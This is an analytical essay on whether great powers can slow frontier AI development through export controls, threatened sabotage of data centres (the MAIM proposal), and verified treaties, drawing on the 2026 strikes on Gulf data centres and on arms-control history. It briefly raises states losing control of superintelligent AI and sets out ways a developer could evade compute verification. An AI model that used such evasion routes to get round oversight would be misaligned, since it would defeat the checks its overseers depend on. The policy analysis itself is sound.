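The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or at least 14 million H100-equivalents. That is about 13 times China's legal stock, or 8 times its total stock if the median estimate of smuggled chips is included. Under the formula, these ratios correspond to lags of roughly nine and eight months. Both are encouragingly close to the measured lag of seven months, but the comparison is rough because national totals do not measure how much computing power any one developer can use, and the value 0.168 is very uncertain.

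Other causes could produce the same lag. American developers may have better methods, data or staff. Chinese developers can learn from American models once these are public, which shortens the lag whatever chips they have. Companies also differ in how long they test a model before releasing it, so release dates don't show exactly when each side reached a capability. Export controls don't account for the whole difference in compute either, since American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Nobody has measured what the lag would be without controls.

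The logarithm in the formula makes the two views even harder to tell apart. If controls halve a rival's compute, its lag grows by only about two and a half months, and if domestic factories double its compute, the lag shrinks by the same amount. Individual gaps have varied by ten months since 2023, so an effect of that size would be difficult to see. It is also of limited use to an outsider who wants to prevent a capability from existing at all, since even with the full average lag, a Chinese developer reaches it seven months after an American one.

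## Can a rival stop a visible project by threat, sabotage or attack?

An embargo leaves a developer free to finish a run on the chips it already has. An outsider who wants to stop that run without the developer's consent must damage the project or make a threat the developer believes. The best-known plan for doing this is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack first.

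### Why a state would sabotage its rival

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state that alone had it could invent weapons fast enough to dominate every other state, even nuclear-armed ones. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it produces superintelligence.

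Nobody has that kind of lead today, since Chinese models trail American ones by months. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a lead of a few months could become decisive after an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The first state to reach that point could pull away from the others. The paper therefore proposes making recursion a red line, an act that a state has warned others it will respond to.

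A rival would respond in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. The first step is spying, followed by covert interference that degrades a training run, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the developer can back down and the attacker can find out whether the milder measure was enough.

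The plan assumes that AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading developers keep billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The heat that lets satellites find a data centre therefore also makes it harder to hide from missiles. Most laboratories have poor security, and their chips come through a fragile supply chain. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money that it would rather spend on getting ahead.

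MAIM's proponents want states to keep things that way by discussing their red lines, putting data centres far from cities, not fortifying them heavily, and eventually accepting inspections, which could show that a suspicious project is harmless. The United States would therefore deliberately leave its own data centres open to Chinese sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction of how states will behave or advice on how they should. A government could accept the prediction but reject the advice, for example by expecting sabotage and building its data centres underground.

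### Deterring a run and compelling a halt

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which is persuading another state not to begin something, from compellence, which is making it stop something already under way. A state that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait, and the threat has worked if nothing happens. A state that wants to compel must set a deadline, or start applying pressure and continue until the other state gives in. Schelling noted that a deadline can be too short for the other side to comply or so long that it has no need to.

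Compellence, or forcing a government to stop a project, is usually harder than deterring it from starting one. A government that abandons a project under threat backs down in public and can no longer say it never wanted the project. It also needs some assurance that the pressure will end once it complies.

A state that threatens a rival's project before construction begins is trying to deter it. If the state instead demands a halt on day 60 of a 145-day training run, it is trying to compel the rival to stop, and it has 85 days left to succeed. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), describes it as deterrence throughout, but most of the steps on its escalation ladder target projects that have already begun. One possible reply is that a developer who foresees those steps will never start. But the big AI projects already exist, and their owners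 are unlikely to see a foreign threat as a reason never to start.

Compelling a halt to a training run is also difficult because outsiders can't easily see whether it has stopped. Satellite images don't distinguish training from other work, so a developer could announce that it had stopped and carry on, or stop and fail to convince anyone. In either case, the threatening state wouldn't know when to lift the pressure.

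### Whether sabotage does more than delay

*Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies standard deterrence theory to MAIM. It distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces the other side that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even a successful project would leave it worse off because the penalty would fall on other things it values. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial, and Abecassis doubts that it can hinder a project enough to deter the other side.

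Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference, and they can go back to a copy saved before the interference began. An attack that damages hardware may only delay the run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack destroyed the same share of a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 145-day run would take 163 days.

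Repeated sabotage would delay a run more. Suppose, for illustration, that a saboteur wastes seven days of work every 30 days. The 145-day run would then take about 189 days. To double its length, the saboteur would have to waste half of all the days while engineers looked for the cause. Abecassis has seen something like this in two tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. He had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop a project. He admits that the sample is small, and the participants had no real chips at risk.

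An extra 44 days could matter a great deal to a state that is about to finish its own model, but much less to one that wants the capability never to exist. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. A government with that access might prefer to copy the weights rather than sabotage the project, which would restore the balance between the rivals without stopping the project.

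Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a related objection in 2025. As Hendrycks and Khoja report it, a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well continue and hope for the best. This is Iklé's complaint about restorative measures applied to AI, with a penalty *P* close to zero.

The two outcomes aren't quite equal, because a developer that halts keeps its chips and can rent them out or use them for inference, whereas a physical attack could destroy them. The threat of such an attack therefore gives the developer a real reason to halt. But covert interference, which a cautious state would try first, spoils the run and leaves most of the hardware working, so the RAND argument is strongest against it. Halting could also be worse for a government than suffering some sabotage if its rival keeps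 going.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Escalating measures would show that state how seriously others took the matter. Threats aimed at recursion in particular would push it towards less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its sites and refused to talk, everyone would know its intentions.

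Most of this is plausible, but it shows only that threats can slow or steer a project. RAND's point was about stopping one, and much of that point stands. Fortification is also weak evidence of bad intentions. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in a first strike. China could do the same for the same reason.

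Hendrycks and Khoja add that they don't expect any state to make an all-out bid if it foresaw such a robust response. They may be right, but that depends on how much the state values the prize, which they have described as total geopolitical power.

Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker could interrupt a single run by hitting one campus, but would have to hit more to stop the developer from resuming elsewhere. If the developer could resume at any of five sites, and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all five would be 59%. With twenty sites it would be 12%. Few countries have twenty sites that could each hold a leading training run, so Mazarr's objection is weaker today than it will be if the number of large data centres keeps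 growing. It will also get stronger as developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability.

### Red lines and false alarms

Anyone who threatens to attack a rival once its project reaches a certain point needs a way to tell when it has. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to expect mistakes.

Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because better methods may matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, and he quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts that end before a foreign agency understands them. The work happens in many places at once, and Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models. The spying that MAIM relies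 on could itself start a crisis, because an agent checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods. The rival would have good reason to feed that agent false information.

An agency can miss a real bid for dominance or see one where there is none. Arnold imagines American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. In this scenario, the United States carries out its sabotage plans and China retaliates.

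Even an agency that is fairly good at recognising a rival's bid for dominance might raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid. The agency would recognise a real bid 90% of the time, and would wrongly report one in 5% of the years without one. (All these numbers are invented.) In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%, so about 73% of the alarms would be false.

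A government might act on the alarm anyway. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's bid is real, *L* the loss if it succeeds, *s* the chance that an attack works and *C* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*sL*).

The table gives the resulting threshold if an attack has an even chance of working.

| Loss from a successful bid, as a multiple of the cost of attacking | Suspicion at which an attack looks worthwhile |
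|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 4 | Above 50% |
| 10 | Above 20% |
| 100 | Above 2% |

After an alarm in the example, *p* is 27%. A government that expected to lose ten times as much from the rival's AI as from attacking would attack, knowing that it was probably wrong. If it expected to lose a hundred times as much, it would be close to attacking before its agency had reported anything. Believing that a rival's superintelligence would be a disaster for it makes a government willing to attack, but also likely to attack by mistake. If it fears nuclear retaliation as much as it fears the rival's AI, it is in the top row and its threat is not credible. The RAND analysts Mazarr quotes foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

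Fear of being attacked first makes this worse. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side suspects the other is about to attack its project and decides to attack first. Waiting for better evidence looks dangerous when both sides can attack, even though it would be sensible if only one could.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of war, but they say that the race for superintelligence creates this risk and that critics wrongly blame MAIM for it. In their view, frightened governments would resort to sabotage anyway, and an agreed escalation ladder would at least make their behaviour more orderly. They are right that a government can panic without such a doctrine. But only the inspections and talks in their plan would reduce false alarms, and a rival has to agree to those.

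They expect the threat of sabotage to win that agreement. Abecassis finds this circular. A state that cannot see whether a rival has crossed a red line cannot credibly threaten to punish it, and without a credible threat the state won't get the inspections. The state could instead threaten something it can see, such as the rival's other data centres or assets unrelated to AI. He thinks that would work more like blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

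Critics also doubt that anyone could say where the red line is. Wildeford and Delaney, as well as Abecassis, raise "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war. AI systems already help researchers write code, and their share of the work can grow gradually until people do very little. Recursion is also nearly invisible from space, since it would consist of AI systems running experiments and writing programs on ordinary chips.

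Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. Laws also work with vague words like "reasonable". Precision isn't essential, but a vague threat still needs an event that both sides would recognise. A national blackout is such an event, and so is an invasion of Taiwan, which is Abecassis's own example of an act that Washington deters with deliberate ambiguity. The automation of research may not include one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose regular talks between governments, which could narrow the disagreement, but only if each side says roughly what it is doing.

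Abecassis cites people who think a recursion could finish before outsiders noticed and reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to this objection. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. These are forecasts of something that has never happened, so neither side can prove its case. If the slower forecasts are right, a state that had prepared in advance would have time for covert sabotage, which needs no coalition or public debate. But an agency might spend much of that time finding out that the recursion had begun.

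### Whether the saboteur can itself be deterred

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons will survive to strike back, and nearly all of those will get through. AI sabotage lacks these guarantees, since the victim may never learn who was responsible and the sabotage may fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison misreads the plan. MAIM involves interrupting a project before it becomes dangerous, whereas MAD relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. They liken MAIM to American pre-emption against Iran's nuclear programme, though the bombing left Iran's uranium stock unverified. Sabotage can spoil a training run even if nobody can identify the culprit, and a developer who expects sabotage may be deterred without knowing who would carry it out.

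The reply answers the objection about attribution, but only for sabotage meant to do damage. On the escalation ladder, sabotage also has to send a message. If engineers blame a failed run on faulty chips, their government won't know that a rival has objected, and it won't back down. If the government blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against a bystander. An attacker that wants to send a message therefore has to identify itself to the victim, and then it faces the victim's response.

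That response is the more serious problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that danger before it disabled an American AI project, and it might prefer to risk American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja use nearly the same threat as their example of a vague red line that works. But that threat deters large cyberattacks on infrastructure, which are one of the steps on their own ladder. If it is as effective as they say, it protects data centres as well as power stations from sabotage. Pre-emption doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a state can also threaten to retaliate against a pre-emptive attack.

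Some American analysts would rather strengthen that protection. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens them and makes their progress hard to judge. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Mazarr wants the great powers to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive an attack. A country that followed any of this advice would be harder to sabotage, and if it hid or dispersed its sites, it would also be harder to watch. MAIM therefore depends on countries leaving their AI projects exposed, which any of them can stop doing on its own.

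These disputes stem from a disagreement about what superintelligence would be worth. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use. No single moment would then give one country control over the rest, or give its rivals a reason to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a sudden leap. If they are right, a rival has more reason to attack, but the developer also has more reason to carry on. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states would race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because they would consider certain defeat worse. MAIM works best when superintelligence would be valuable enough to alarm a rival but not so valuable that the developer would accept any loss to get it. Nobody knows whether AI will stay in that range for long.

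### The strikes on Gulf data centres

The critics' arguments were theoretical when they made them. The first evidence of what happens when a state attacks large data centres came from the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026.

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

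Amazon groups its data centres into zones set some distance apart, so that one can take over if another fails. The drones had struck two of the three zones in the UAE. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that Amazon told customers to back up their data at once, direct traffic away from the area and consider moving their work to other regions. The outages stayed local, unlike earlier worldwide outages caused by software faults. Chan quotes an expert who said that losing one data centre matters little to Amazon, but losing several in a zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

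The lasting damage was worse than the first reports suggested. In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole Bahrain region went out of service. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that in September Amazon still could not restore access there or to one of its UAE zones, though it had tried every option for recovering what customers had left behind. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the data loss as permanent. But most customers in Bahrain had moved out before the April failure.

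Iran's motives are less certain. An early report, Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), could not say whether Iran had aimed at Amazon. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, to harm the Gulf states and American companies and to make ordinary people feel the war's effects. It thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers, and work can move from one site to another. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military.

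### Two reported strikes in Tehran

Data centres in Tehran also came under attack, though the reports vary in quality. On 11 March a strike hit a building belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London, called it the bank's digital security centre and reported that the missile had destroyed it (*Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran*, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), relying on an Iranian news agency, described an administrative building, and Iran's foreign minister spoke of a bank branch full of employees. The bank clearly lost a building. Its online services were also down, but a suspected cyberattack had already disrupted them the day before. None of these accounts connects the site with AI.

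On the night of 5 April, a strike damaged the data centre of Sharif University of Technology, which supports Iran's national AI platform, according to The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*, citing Turkey's Anadolu Agency. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) gives much the same account from Iranian state media and adds that the strike hit a mosque and laboratories. Israel had said it would attack military facilities inside Iranian universities, and did not present this as a campaign against AI. Neither report gives the number of chips or mentions a training run. The strike probably hit a data centre that a government used for its own AI programme, but there is no evidence that it stopped a model from being trained.

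### From the Gulf to a nuclear power

The Gulf strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Drones got through in a country with modern air defences, and one of the richest companies in the world could not repair everything in six months. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but Chan notes that these are there to keep out intruders. Kahn adds that a data centre depends on exposed equipment outside its server halls, so an attacker may not need to hit the halls.

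A training run might be disrupted more than Amazon's customers were. A bank can move its app to any region with a few spare servers, but a developer that loses 100,000 chips halfway through a run needs another cluster of about that size. Even with a saved copy of the model, the developer might have to push other work aside or wait for new hardware. So *s* may be fairly high for a single site.

The strikes are much weaker evidence about *r*, the chance that someone decides to attack. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Iran and had killed its supreme leader, so Iran had little left to lose by hitting an American company's buildings. The data centres stood in two small countries without nuclear weapons. Those who attacked Sharif University also risked little, because they were already at war with a state that could not respond with nuclear weapons. But a government at peace with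 China or the United States would have to start the war itself, by attacking the home territory of a nuclear power over a project whose purpose it could only guess at. The developer might then resume the run somewhere else a few weeks later.

Once a war has started, it is hard to keep to the steps of an escalation ladder. After the bank strike, Iran's military command threatened economic and banking targets linked to the United States and Israel. The news agency Tasnim published a list of possible targets that included the offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. Tasnim said Iran's range of targets was growing as the war spread to infrastructure. Two nuclear powers that began by attacking each other's data centres could widen their targets in the same way, and neither could be sure where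 the other would stop.

American projects abroad are more exposed than those at home. Kahn mentions a campus planned for Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI site outside the United States. An attack on it would hurt American companies but would not strike American soil, so a rival might see less risk of nuclear retaliation. It is therefore easier to imagine a rival stopping a run in the Gulf than in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

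By September the UAE was already considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The MAIM proposal predicts that cost and heat will discourage building underground, but that prediction was about developers who had not yet lost a building. If the UAE goes ahead, its next sites will be harder to hit and possibly harder to see.

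## Can great powers turn mutual visibility into a binding agreement?

A government that won't risk attacking a rival's data centres may still get the rival to stop training by offering to stop as well. Each government holds back because it can see the other doing the same, and because it expects that its own cheating would lead the other to resume. The wronged government can resume training on its own territory, without persuading an ally or risking a war. This makes reciprocal restraint the best case for the view that visibility brings control.

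### A bargain between two developers

Suppose two states, A and B, can both train very large models, and each must decide whether to stop or continue. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| A continues | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

A and B would both rather stop and get 3 each than race and get 1 each. But if A expects B to stop, A can get 4 by continuing. If A expects B to continue, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. B's promise to stop doesn't help if A can't tell whether B is keeping it.

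Now let each side promise to stop for as long as it sees that the other has stopped. If B cheats, A notices in time with probability *d* and goes back to training, which leaves both in the race. If A doesn't notice, B gets 4. On average, cheating is worth *d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4 to B, while keeping the promise is worth 3. B does better to keep it once *d* is above a third. More generally, if *T* is the value of being the only one to continue, *J* the value of joint restraint and *Q* the value of a race, B keeps its promise when

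*d* ≥ (*T* − *J*) ÷ (*T* − *Q*).

Detection also protects the honest side. If B cheats, A gets nothing unless it notices, in which case it gets the same 1 it would have had in a race. With *d* at 0.9, A loses very little on average by trusting B, even if B is lying.

Iklé thought this restorative response would deter very little. He was right about a violator who loses nothing when the agreement collapses, but here the collapse cuts B's payoff from 3 to 1, a penalty that was missing from his example.

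The required *d* rises quickly with the prize, however.

| Value of being the only one to continue | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 98% |

A government that expects superintelligence to give its owner control of the world falls near the bottom of this table, where satellites alone are not enough. The timing of detection also matters. If A notices B's 145-day run on day 100 and begins an identical run that day, B still finishes 100 days before A.

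Inspectors can show A that B is cheating, but this won't deter B if it prefers a race to mutual restraint. Suppose B expects to win a race and values it at 3.5. Cheating then brings B at least 3.5, even if A always detects it, while restraint brings only 3. The formula gives a required detection probability of 200%, which is impossible.

A government may instead prefer stopping together to continuing alone. If B fears losing control of its own AI, it might value continuing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then want to stop as long as it thought A was at least 50% likely to stop too, so verification would only have to reassure B that A was likely enough to stop.

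### Inspections that reveal too much

In the table, detection costs nothing. In practice a state may have to admit its rival's inspectors, who will see more than they came for. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, make this the main reason why states arm so much and agree on limits so seldom. They model a state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first state keeps to a deal if

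[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λM* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. *M* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than after being caught, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward the cheater puts at risk, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*, which is higher when a state can arm faster and more reliably.

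There is also a maximum amount of monitoring a deal can allow. Monitoring may expose military bases, weak defences or the whereabouts of leaders, and beyond some point the watching state would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. Agreement is possible only if the minimum needed is below this maximum.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how inspections can fail when they also threaten a leader's security. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how he was protected. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide.

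States had more success limiting arms when they could check compliance without sending in inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in open shipyards, and relied on spies and newspapers to count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Checking those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how poorly it had prepared for war.

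Negotiators can reduce this obstacle by designing inspections well. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much more limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

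Coe and Vaynman chose arms races that differ widely in period and weapons, and by their count these make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Other scholars blame domestic politics for many of the same failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks prevail because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a politician who dislikes a treaty can always cite the risk of spying.

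The model may be too optimistic about AI agreements because it assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that everyone learns immediately when a cheater succeeds. A state that secretly trains an AI model could keep it hidden. The trade-off also looks severe for AI, because an inspector who can confirm what a training run is doing may be close enough to steal the weights or the methods, and the facility's floor plan would be useful to a saboteur.

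### Civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this problem worst. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so they compare 24 kinds of armament on two other features. The first is whether an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. The second, which they call integration, is how many other military and civilian activities depend on the technology. Integration matters because someone inspecting a widely used technology also learns about the activities that depend on it.

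| Easy to tell military from civilian use? | How widely used | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Long-range ballistic missiles | Agreements, with several ways to check them |
| Yes | Widely | Warships, combat aircraft | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | Narrowly | Nuclear technology | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| No | Widely | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons | Almost none |

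States could tolerate nuclear inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor technology, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last row, which they call the "dead zone", and expect insurmountable obstacles to controlling it. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI except in its code, and AI will be part of so many systems that states won't let anyone examine that code. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments instead regulate what states do with AI, but then a state can respond only after the harm has happened.

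Their forecast is about telling military AI from civilian AI, but inspectors would not need to do that if a rule forbade every training run above a compute threshold. They would still have to tell a large training run from other work, which is very hard from outside the building. Inspections could also still expose unrelated secrets, since the same data centre may hold medical records, trading systems and intelligence files. Large training runs might therefore be comparable to warships, on which states reached only narrow agreements.

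### What satellites could count in SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. A similar American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by 1969 were good enough for each side to check the other without inspectors.

The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years. Satellites could reliably count missile silos, which are large holes that take many months to dig. Each government promised to verify the agreement by its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to hide launchers deliberately. The satellites already existed, so the agreement mostly gave each government the right to continue spying it already did. Neither government could force the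 other to stop building silos, but each accepted the freeze because it could see that the other was keeping to it.

Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. The American Minuteman III already carried three. Both countries kept adding warheads to their permitted launchers, so the arms race shifted to warheads.

An AI agreement modelled on SALT I would limit the number and electrical power of large data centres. Governments could check most of this by satellite, without entering the buildings. But better training methods would let the same data centres do more, just as extra warheads let each missile hit more targets under SALT I. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold every year during a five-year freeze, the same chips could do work at the end that would have taken almost 7,800 times as many chips at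 the start. The trend may not last that long, and the true rate may be lower, but even a threefold yearly fall would multiply what the chips could do by 243.

A cap on data centres would also restrict inference, which earns developers money and which both governments may be unwilling to limit. SALT I did not raise this problem because the missile launchers it limited had no other use.

### What inspectors could check in a data centre

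Limiting AI training without limiting other computing requires someone to inspect what data centres are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, divides this task in two. A developer would declare what it is doing with its large clusters, and inspectors would check that the declaration is true and that it omits nothing at known or hidden data centres.

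A developer that declares a training run could give inspectors its code, its data and some of the copies of the model it saved during training. The inspectors would choose two of these copies, repeat the training between them on a small cluster that both governments trust, and check whether the result matches the second copy. A false declaration would probably fail this test, but researchers still need to find ways to detect code and data designed to pass it.

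Inspectors would then add up the declared jobs and compare the total with what the site's chips could have done, for example by measuring electricity. The size of the error matters a great deal here. The site with 100,000 H100s described earlier performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. If inspectors could measure its total only to within 5%, a developer could hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the uncertainty, more than seven times what DeepSeek used to train V3. (The 5% is an assumption, and nobody has yet run such a check between rival states.)

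Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which might eventually do the whole job if states built it out fully:

- security features in the chip that record what it has done
- devices that copy the traffic between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure quantities such as power, combined with repeated samples of the training
- protected channels for whistleblowers
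- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

Chip features, taps and sensors could give inspectors the most information, but they are not ready. Chip features might leave the smallest margin for error, but the two governments would have to trust hardware that one of them may have designed. Taps and sensors could work with existing chips, but engineers still have to build suitable devices and show that a state can't fool them. Baker and colleagues expect that a developer could get around all three until they are ready. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little new technology and could start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

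Much of the proposed equipment is meant to work like the 1987 missile sensor, which checked one fact and revealed nothing else. A device that both sides have examined could analyse the traffic inside the building and report only whether it matched the declaration. If engineers can make this work, it would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. It would not help with hidden sites, because nobody can attach a device to a chip they have not found. To find those sites, states would still depend on informants, spies, sales records and satellites.

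### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed plan for a binding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone. Their proposed treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

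The draft would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could examine the run's code and data and would allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

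These limits are low. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the permitted maximum, and the 145-day run in earlier examples would exceed it by a factor of 500. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods would make permitted runs more powerful.

For the same reason, the treaty would restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without telling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the thresholds last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this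 research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, informants and intelligence.

Every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register them. The proposal would tolerate the risk from smaller sets because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the forbidden threshold. New chips would be monitored from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them, could take part without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

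Satellites would do little to help enforce a limit this low. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days while drawing only about 1.5 megawatts. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find clusters of that size, and they expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100 H100s. Local police and tax officials could find many of these clusters, but only if their own government wanted them to. The treaty is therefore weakest against a government that signs it and then helps its own developers cheat.

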